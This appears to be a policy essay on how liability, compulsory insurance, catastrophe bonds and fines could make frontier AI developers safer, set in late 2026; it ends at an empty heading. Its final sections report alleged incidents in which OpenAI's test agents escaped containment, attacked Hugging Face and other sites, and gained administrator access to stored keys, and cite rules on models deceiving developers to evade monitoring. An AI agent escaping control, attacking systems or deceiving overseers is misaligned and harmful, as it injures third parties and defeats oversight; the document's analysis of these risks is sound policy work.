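Liability may discourage useful products because developers pay for the harm without collecting all the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $150m a year to society and the developer collects $80m of that. Under strict liability, testing and damages cost the developer $90m a year, so it withdraws the model and society loses a net $60m a year. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only the $40m for testing and keep the model running. Evidence from medicine gives this worry some support. Courtemanche and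 Garuccio find that caps on damages increase the supply of doctors in some places. Weil and Arnold reply that contracts can divide most of the liability between developers and their customers, and that lawsuits do the most damage where injuries are common even with good care. That is truer of medicine than of AI disasters. A subsidy could reward developers for models that bring large benefits to outsiders without excusing the harm.

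Models with openly available weights are a harder case because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Making the developer pay for all the resulting harm could end free releases, including safe ones. Exempting the developer would favour open release, which leaves developers least able to prevent harm. A reasonable compromise is to hold the developer responsible for dangers it could have discovered before release, including how easily others could remove the safeguards, and to hold deployers responsible for what they add. Holding deployers liable also gives victims someone to sue when the developer is abroad, although it won't help if an anonymous criminal runs the model.

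Liability can't cover all the effects of a race between developers, either. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that no court could sensibly make a company that advances frontier AI pay for the harm its rivals cause in trying to keep up.

Critics such as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the harm developers cause others. Weil's case is stronger for harms that a developer can pay for. For larger harms, near-miss damages require judges and juries to estimate risks much as a regulator would, but with less expertise.

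### American law in late 2026

AI companies have no general exemption from American tort law, and the Trump administration has refused to give them one. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the companies of asking for a "liability shield" while warning that their technology might destroy the world (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

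But refusing an exemption doesn't settle who is liable. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found that the administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that courts have set few precedents on how careful developers must be. It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the customer who instructed it.

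Senators have discussed several ways to fill the gap. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it preserved their existing rights under state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. Other negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans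 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Developers' public statements commit them to less than liability would. At the White House in September, AI executives signed a document that makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely, but President Trump described it as "morally binding". OpenAI told Roll Call it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legally binding safety standards. A company can support such standards and still oppose paying victims when it has met the standards, which is why safe harbours matter so much in this debate.

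Families have also sued chatbot makers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2025, and more families have sued since.

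These cases involve harm to users, and the companies can afford to pay damages, so the judgment-proof problem hardly arises. Causation is the difficult question, because a suicide usually has several causes. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which a later section covers, concerns harm to a third party.

### European law in late 2026

The European Union planned two laws to help people harmed by AI. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused the harm. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive became law and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

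The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causation that the victim has shown to be likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue the importer. Free and open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

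The directive imposes narrower liability than the strict liability in Shavell's model. It makes manufacturers liable only for harm caused by defects, and in most cases they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often don't know what a new model can do.

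Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law, as would someone who lost a job opportunity because of a biased hiring tool. The directive also provides only for compensation, so European courts can't use it to charge developers extra for near misses.

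## Requiring insurance or financial guarantees

A developer that can pay only $2bn has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Governments can change this by requiring the developer to carry insurance or provide some other guarantee that the full damages will be paid. The developer then pays for the whole risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens. It would not buy this much cover voluntarily, because in the running example, insuring the full $10bn would cost about $100m a year, while the damages it would otherwise pay average only $20m a year.

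### How an insurer can make a developer more careful

A fair premium equals the damages the insurer expects to pay. For $10bn of cover, this premium is $100m a year without the extra testing and $50m with it. The testing costs $40m, so the developer pays $90m if it tests and $100m if it doesn't. It would face the same costs under strict liability if it had $10bn of its own.

But the insurer may not be able to tell how good the testing is, and may cut the premium by less than the testing reduces the risk.

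| How the premium responds to testing | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the full $50m | $100m | $90m | Yes |
| Falls by half as much, $25m | $100m | $115m | No |
| Doesn't change | $100m | $140m | No |

The premium has to reflect at least 80% of the reduction in risk, because testing that costs $40m must save at least $40m.

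Inspection can close the gap. If the insurer spends $3m a year on inspections that let it price the testing accurately, it can charge $53m, and a developer that tests pays $93m in total. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became about 30% safer.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't test, which is simpler than working out the right discount. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use a second login check besides the password. A condition like this fails if another insurer will provide cover without it.

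A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, is less useful here. Suppose the developer pays the first $2bn of any disaster and insures the other $8bn. If the premium reflects half the reduction in risk, testing saves the developer $20m in premiums and $10m in damages, which is still too little to justify testing. The deductible would have to be $6bn, which is more than the developer has.

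Insurance can also make a customer less careful, which is called moral hazard. Suppose a cheaper test, costing $6m a year, would also halve the risk. An uninsured developer would run it, because it saves $10m in expected damages. If the law then makes the developer insure the full $10bn for a flat $100m a year, the test saves the developer nothing, so the developer stops running it. Requiring insurance can therefore increase harm if the premium doesn't depend on what the developer does.

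### Oil wells in Texas

Some of the best evidence on compulsory guarantees comes from Texas. Oil and gas producers there are supposed to plug their old wells and clean up pollution, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the bill to the state. A 2001 law made producers post bonds, in which a private company promises, for a fee, to pay if the producer fails to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the fee depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

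*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to measure the rule's effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its licence, in a month that it had not chosen and could not change, according to the online appendix. Producers therefore came under the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety, which helps to separate the rule's effects from those of changes in oil prices or other industry-wide events.

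Small producers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large producers' violations hardly changed. This fits the judgment-proof problem, since large producers already had enough money to lose. Many small producers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records, which explains part of the improvement. The lost production was expensive, and Boomhower thinks some of it may have cost society more than it was worth.

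Few companies train the most capable AI models, so forcing one out of the market would reduce competition more than forcing out a small oil producer. Doing so could still be worthwhile if the company can't afford a fair price for the risk it creates.

The Texas bonds were also small. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, told state legislators that a producer could post a $2,000 bond for a 1,000-foot well, when plugging a well cost $23,000 on average. Bonds can change behaviour even when they are too small to pay for the damage, because a company that has to guarantee a producer's bond will check the producer's record first. But the public still has to pay for most of the damage. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the state's cost of cleaning up abandoned wells at a record $202m.

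The federal government has made the same mistake. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites an official finding that the average bond on federal land was $2,122 per well in 2019, about 3% of the estimated clean-up cost of $71,000. The government later raised the minimum amounts but has now proposed returning them to their 1950s and 1960s levels. Utah, by contrast, now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A law that requires a guarantee should raise the amount automatically as costs and risks rise.

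Regulators could instead make an AI developer hold the money itself. Under strict liability, the developer in the running example would find testing profitable only if it had at least $8bn to lose, so it would have to set aside another $6bn. If safe assets earn six percentage points less than the developer could earn by investing in its business, this would cost $360m a year. Insurance should be cheaper because an insurer can use the same capital to back many risks, such as fires and hurricanes, that are unlikely to cause large losses in the same year.

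### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at a price electricity companies could afford. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the law's layers of coverage. (Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, funded the report.) Each plant operator buys private insurance for the first part of any loss. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of every reactor in the country pay a charge. The federal government backs both layers.

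A similar charge would raise a lot of money from AI developers. Suppose there are five developers like the one in the running example, and each has to pay $2bn if any of them causes a disaster. Together they could pay the full $10bn.

However, the charge does little to make any one developer test. A disaster of its own would still cost it only $2bn, so its own testing still saves it only $10m a year. But if all five test, each spends $40m on testing and its expected payments fall from about $100m a year to about $50m. Each would therefore gain from a binding agreement that all five will test, and would have a reason to check that the others comply. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, as a later section describes.

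American Nuclear Insurers, which covers operators' liability to third parties, employs nuclear engineers to inspect nuclear plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) partly credits insurers with a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. How much they contributed is hard to know because federal regulators and other operators were inspecting the same plants.

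### Fire and cyber insurance

In 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, American fire insurers backed a testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories. Supporters of private AI verifiers cite it as a company-funded checker that people trust. Weil replies that the laboratory earned this trust while it worked for insurers, who lost money when it approved something dangerous.

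Fire insurers also had a stronger reason than homeowners to pay for safety. Building one house of brick makes nearby houses less likely to burn. The owner gets only part of the total benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets most of it.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to make companies more secure. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover, set few requirements for customers and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks.

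Insurers sometimes reduced lawsuits instead of harm. After a breach, some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account could be used as evidence of negligence. The customer was then less likely to lose in court, but also less likely to fix the problem. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks the remedy is to require disclosure of incidents and to make liability depend less on proof of negligence.

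Insurers did all this while making money. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost them about $3bn, yet Trout reports that claims and related costs took only 32% of that year's American cyber premiums. An insurer can price a group of customers correctly from their size and industry, without knowing which of them are careful. Cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, which may help them identify the careful ones.

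### When insurance reduces harm

Trout argues that two conditions determine whether insurance reduces harm overall. First, customers must already be taking too little care, for instance because they couldn't pay for a disaster, are racing their rivals or underestimate rare events. Otherwise the insurer has nothing to improve, and moral hazard makes things worse. Second, the insurer must have the means and a reason to make customers more careful.

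Research on pollution fits this account. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led companies to pollute more, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

The second condition is more likely to hold when an insurer has a few large customers instead of thousands of small ones, and when a single claim could cause it serious losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Clear, strict liability also helps, because the insurer then saves more by preventing accidents than by hiring lawyers. Insurance is poorly suited to harms that appear decades later. By the time asbestos victims sued, for example, the companies and managers responsible were often gone.

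Trout opposes requiring many AI companies to carry perhaps $100m of cover each, because insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2bn of cover each for specified catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive has little independence from the company it is supposed to check.

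Trout prefers a mutual insurer, a non-profit owned by the developers it insures. They could lend it engineers and would receive any surplus. If developers failed to set one up, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either would be the only insurer in this market, which Trout sees as an advantage.

A single insurer would have a strong reason to pay for research that rivals can copy. Suppose it covered five developers for $10bn each and expected $500m a year in claims. A $40m project that halved the risk at all five would save it $250m a year. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, each would save only $50m and would prefer another to pay. But developers couldn't go elsewhere if a single insurer were slow, expensive or wrong.

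Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures AI agents and could gain from such a requirement. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC didn't fund it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Trout wrote with two of AIUC's founders in September 2026, proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research.

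In the running example, the proposed $2bn of cover would not be enough if the insurer charged a fair price. Added to the developer's own $2bn, it would raise the saving from testing to $20m a year, half of what the testing costs. The developer would need at least $6bn of cover for testing to pay for itself.

Insurers would charge much more than the fair price, though. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6–10% of the maximum payout, and that they might offer none above about $500m. At that rate, $2bn of cover would cost $120m–200m a year, although the insurer would expect to pay out only $20m. If testing halved such a premium, the developer would test. But a premium so far above the expected payout could make the developer give up a useful model, which is a good argument for a mutual insurer that returns the premiums it doesn't need.

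### Who should cover the larger losses

Weil proposes a broader role for insurers, in which the developer's insurer would replace the licensed verifier that other proposals rely on. The government would set the minimum cover. Policies would last a year and cover everything the developer does. A large training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Weil argues that the government would not need AI expertise, because it would only have to check that insurers could pay.

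An insurer has more to lose from a bad assessment than a verifier does, but the loss may not come for years. If the yearly risk is 1%, an insurer that charges far too little has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses throughout that time and leave the loss to their successors. Weil concedes that premiums will be a poor measure of extreme risks, since the insurer couldn't pay for those either. Weil would require insurers to publish their assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. This restores some of the need for public expertise, because somebody has to know when an assessment is false.

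Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they could work. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

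The suggested price is

yearly payment = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

where the multiple, the extra return that investors want for taking an uncertain risk, is between 4 and 6. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, so developers would pay 10–14% of the money in the fund. If five developers each paid $10m a year, they could support $350m–500m of cover. The 2% is a guess, and the total is at most a twentieth of the disaster in the running example.

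To reward safety, the payment would also rise or fall with an independent safety score. If it followed the risk exactly, each developer would need about $0.9bn–1.2bn of bonds before testing became worthwhile. That is much less than the $6bn of fairly priced insurance, because investors charge several times the expected loss. But both the safety score and the event that triggers a payout would have to be hard to game. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow, while using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources, is faster but may not match the harm. Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of investors' technology shares.

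The government could cover losses above these layers. The United States did this for terrorism after insurers lost $32.5bn in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then withdrew or restricted cover. A public guarantee keeps insurance available, but it subsidises risky companies if the government doesn't charge for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, makes this criticism of the terrorism programme, according to CSIS. It prefers the nuclear model, in which about $500m of private cover and then an industry fund in the low tens of billions are used before the government pays anything.

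| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | What makes a developer safer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow requirement | A mutual or joint pool, for about $2bn or more per developer | Premiums, conditions and pressure from other members | Developers have no alternative insurer |
| Weil's broader requirement | The developer's insurer | Premiums and conditions | Insurers may underprice rare disasters |
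| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Lower payments for a better safety score | The score and the trigger may be poor measures |
| Charge on every developer | The whole industry | Pressure from rivals | Little effect on a developer acting alone |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Nothing, unless the government charges for the risk | Moral hazard |

These can be combined. A sensible order is for the developer to pay first, then its insurer, then the industry and investors, and the government last, so that everyone who can reduce the risk has money at stake.

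### The AI insurance market in 2026

In 2026 many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have applied to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. Many filings use standard wording that became available in January. W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an unfounded accusation. Insurers don't always use their permission to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so.

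Most older insurance policies don't mention AI. AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither include nor exclude them (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Insurers aren't charging for this risk, so these customers pay the same whether or not their agents are dangerous. A law requiring every policy to state whether it covers AI would at least make the price of that coverage visible.

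New policies are appearing too:

- Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla covers invented facts and poor performance, up to $25m per customer.
- AIUC offers up to $50m. Customers must meet its safety standard for AI agents, and outsiders test them every quarter.
- CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

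Some buyers now have to answer detailed questions. Insurers ask for records of bias tests and for rules on when a person must review an AI system's work, according to Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*

Few prices are public. Trout's price range of 6–10% of the maximum payout is for catastrophe cover that is mostly still hypothetical. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the maximum payout, and insurance against technology companies' professional mistakes costs 0.3–3%. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for a policy that explicitly covered generative AI.

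The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks. In the running example, $300m of fairly priced cover would add only $1.5m a year to what the developer saves by testing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

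CSIS warns that exclusions could discourage companies from using AI, and calls for public data on incidents, licensed verifiers and a government backstop. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will probably develop, as it did for cyber risks. An exclusion can even make a large deployer more careful, since it has to pay for any harm itself, but if a small deployer can't pay, the exclusion mainly leaves victims without compensation.

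### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Weil argues that insurers can price AI catastrophes without a record of past losses, contrary to a common objection, because they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. It can base that price on a model's capabilities, its safety test results and how widely people use it, and charge more if the developer refuses to share this information. Trout adds that stress-testing an AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

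By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. An official estimate at the time was one in 20,000. The insurers were much closer, and Trout says they were right to within a factor of about ten. That was impressive for the time, but if an insurer underestimated the risk in the running example by a factor of ten, testing would cut the premium by only $5m.

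Reactors also change slowly, while a developer may release several models a year. Trout finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about, even very uncertain ones, and badly with those they haven't. They didn't foresee the September 11 attacks, and many had no idea how much they would owe businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers and governments could prepare by working through possible AI disasters together every year.

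An insurance premium that only roughly reflects risk is still useful. If the premium depends only on how many people use a model, it gives the developer no reason to test the model, but it does give the developer a reason to limit risky uses. An insurer that can't calculate how much testing should lower the premium can still require testing as a condition of coverage.

The objection is strongest against a law that requires billions of dollars of cover immediately. If no insurer will sell that much, the law effectively bans frontier development. A legislature could avoid this by starting with an amount that insurers can supply and raising it on a published schedule while a mutual insurer builds up its funds.

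### What insurance can't cover

Some losses are too large for insurance to cover. Weil notes that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any private fund could pay, and that courts might not function after the worst AI disasters. Insurance can help prevent such losses only indirectly, through precautions that also reduce ordinary losses. For example, an insurer may require policyholders to contain models during tests, protect them from theft and monitor AI agents. It has no reason to require a precaution that works only against extreme disasters.

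Insurers could also face many losses at once. Insurance usually works because most customers don't have a bad year at the same time, but thousands of companies may rely on one AI model. If it has a serious flaw, they could all make claims together. An insurer's policies may therefore look diversified when they all depend on the same developer.

Insurers generally won't pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose, so compulsory insurance doesn't deter a user who intends to commit fraud. Liability insurance also doesn't cover harm for which nobody can sue. Mark's recommender may make a whole country slightly more hostile, but no single user could prove how much they lost, so his insurer would never receive a claim.

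## Setting legal duties, inspections and fines

A government can act without waiting for a victim who can sue. It can order the developer in the running example to do the extra testing, send inspectors to check whether it did, and fine it if it didn't. If the government acts before any disaster, the developer is still solvent and can pay the fine.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that safety rules work better than liability when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to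 keep checking every company.

The developer in the running example could pay for only a fifth of its $10bn disaster, which is a good reason to have a rule. But the rule could do more harm than good if the regulator knows too little. Suppose a second developer has a much less capable model, so the same $40m of testing would prevent only $10m of expected harm a year. If both developers must test, society gains $10m a year from the first and loses $30m a year from the second. A regulator that could tell them apart would exempt the second, but the first would then try to make its own model look less capable.

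Shavell concluded that governments should usually combine rules with liability. The rules can then be less demanding than they would be on their own, because liability gives companies that pose unusually high risks a reason to do more. Shavell also argued that obeying the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits, since companies would then do only what the rules require. This is another argument against a generous safe harbour.

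### How large a fine has to be

For a fine to deter violations, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. The same condition applies to a verifier tempted to skimp on checks.

Skipping the testing saves the developer $40m a year but adds $10m in expected damages, for a net gain of $30m. If the regulator catches 25% of developers that skip it, the fine must exceed $120m ($30m / 25%) to make skipping unprofitable. If the regulator catches 10%, the fine must exceed $300m.

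A developer that skips the testing can also get ahead of rivals that obey the rule. If that lead is worth another $25m a year, the fine must exceed $220m to deter the developer.

Mistakes by the regulator also raise the fine needed to deter developers from skipping the testing. If the regulator wrongly fines 5% of developers that did the testing, obeying lowers the chance of a fine from 25% to 5%. Offsetting the original $30m gain from skipping it then requires a fine above $150m.

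The economist Gary Becker observed in 1968 that a government can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. In principle, a $2bn fine would deter the developer even if the regulator caught only 2% of violations. But few judges would bankrupt a company for skipping a test, and a developer that expects leniency will ignore the official maximum.

### When a fine becomes a price

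A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it penalises, whereas this arithmetic predicts only that it will have no effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels (about $3) per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness at those centres rose to almost twice its earlier level, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed high.

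Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they kept coming late, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small charge. Another explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy. The experiment was small and can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that large fines fail, since the fine was only 10 shekels, compared with a monthly fee of about 1,400.

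Some of an AI company's staff may feel guilty about skipping a test, and its managers may be unsure how harshly the government would react. A low maximum fine would reassure them. A law can make clear that paying a fine doesn't make a violation acceptable by raising the fine for repeated violations and eventually having the government order the company to stop. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would allow such an order.

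### Maximum fines for AI developers

The main American state laws set fixed maximum fines, while the European Union's AI Act scales the maximum to turnover. The last column shows what it would take to reach the $120m required in the running example.

| Law | Maximum fine | Scaled to turnover? | Position in December 2026 | What would reach $120m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | No | In force since January 2026 | 120 violations |
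| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 41 violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Yes | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | One violation, with turnover of $4bn |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher | Yes | First bans in force since February 2025 | One violation, with turnover of $1.7bn |

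The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with more than $500m in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. The maximum fine does not increase with revenue above $500m. Smaller developers of such models have some duties too, but the act's fines don't apply to them.

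SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The developer writes its own framework and risks a fine for breaking it, so it has a reason to promise as little as possible. In the running example, SB 53 would require the $40m of testing only if the developer had committed to it.

The act's reporting rules also leave out many near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computer systems without its developer having to report it.

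New York's law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators cut the original maximum fines of $10m and $30m by 90% to bring them closer to California's. Even a $30m fine would have matched the developer's gain only if the state caught every violation.

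The EU's duties for general-purpose models are more demanding. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers or order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

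The American laws may not last. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, released in June, that could override both states' laws for three years while creating federal duties and penalties. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI is also challenging a Californian law on disclosing training data, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws.

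Less than six weeks after California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it with a new model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's fines, so a watchdog can do little more than complain publicly.

### California's case against OpenAI

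On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew could carry out cyberattacks, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped from the test environment, and that hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

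According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The other targets alleged in the complaint include the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that agents allegedly gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

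Bonta is relying on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which allegedly include OpenAI's statements about safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and critical infrastructure. Neither law requires the state to prove a large financial loss, which matters because the known damage to Hugging Face was limited. Hugging Face's own investigation found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

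California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A total of $120m would require 24,000 violations by each defendant.

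That is possible if the court counts misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a similar one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. But OpenAI's penalty would then depend on how widely it spread its reassurances and hardly at all on how dangerous its tests were.

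An injunction, a court order to change the company's practices, could do more. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor them continuously. The state would then know what to check, and OpenAI would risk further penalties for contempt of court if it disobeyed. However, the order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would need expert help to write a sensible technical standard.

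Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Unlike a fixed fine, the amount would then depend on what the company gained. In the running example, taking back a single year's $30m gain would not be enough, because with a 25% chance of detection the developer would expect to lose only $7.5m. If the court took back the gains from every year since the developer stopped testing, the developer would eventually lose nearly everything it had gained, and a moderate fine on top would make obeying the better choice. The gain is hard to work out, though, because it could be the cost of the missing precautions or all the profit from the unsafely developed model, and the second figure might be a hundred times the first.

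According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents. It also denies stonewalling and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

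Other labs have the same problem. That doesn't excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but the suit will deter other developers only if they expect similar treatment. If they conclude instead that OpenAI was sued because it published reports and admitted to more than 80 incidents, they will record and disclose less. California should therefore seek much smaller penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly, as with other near misses.

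### What inspections achieve

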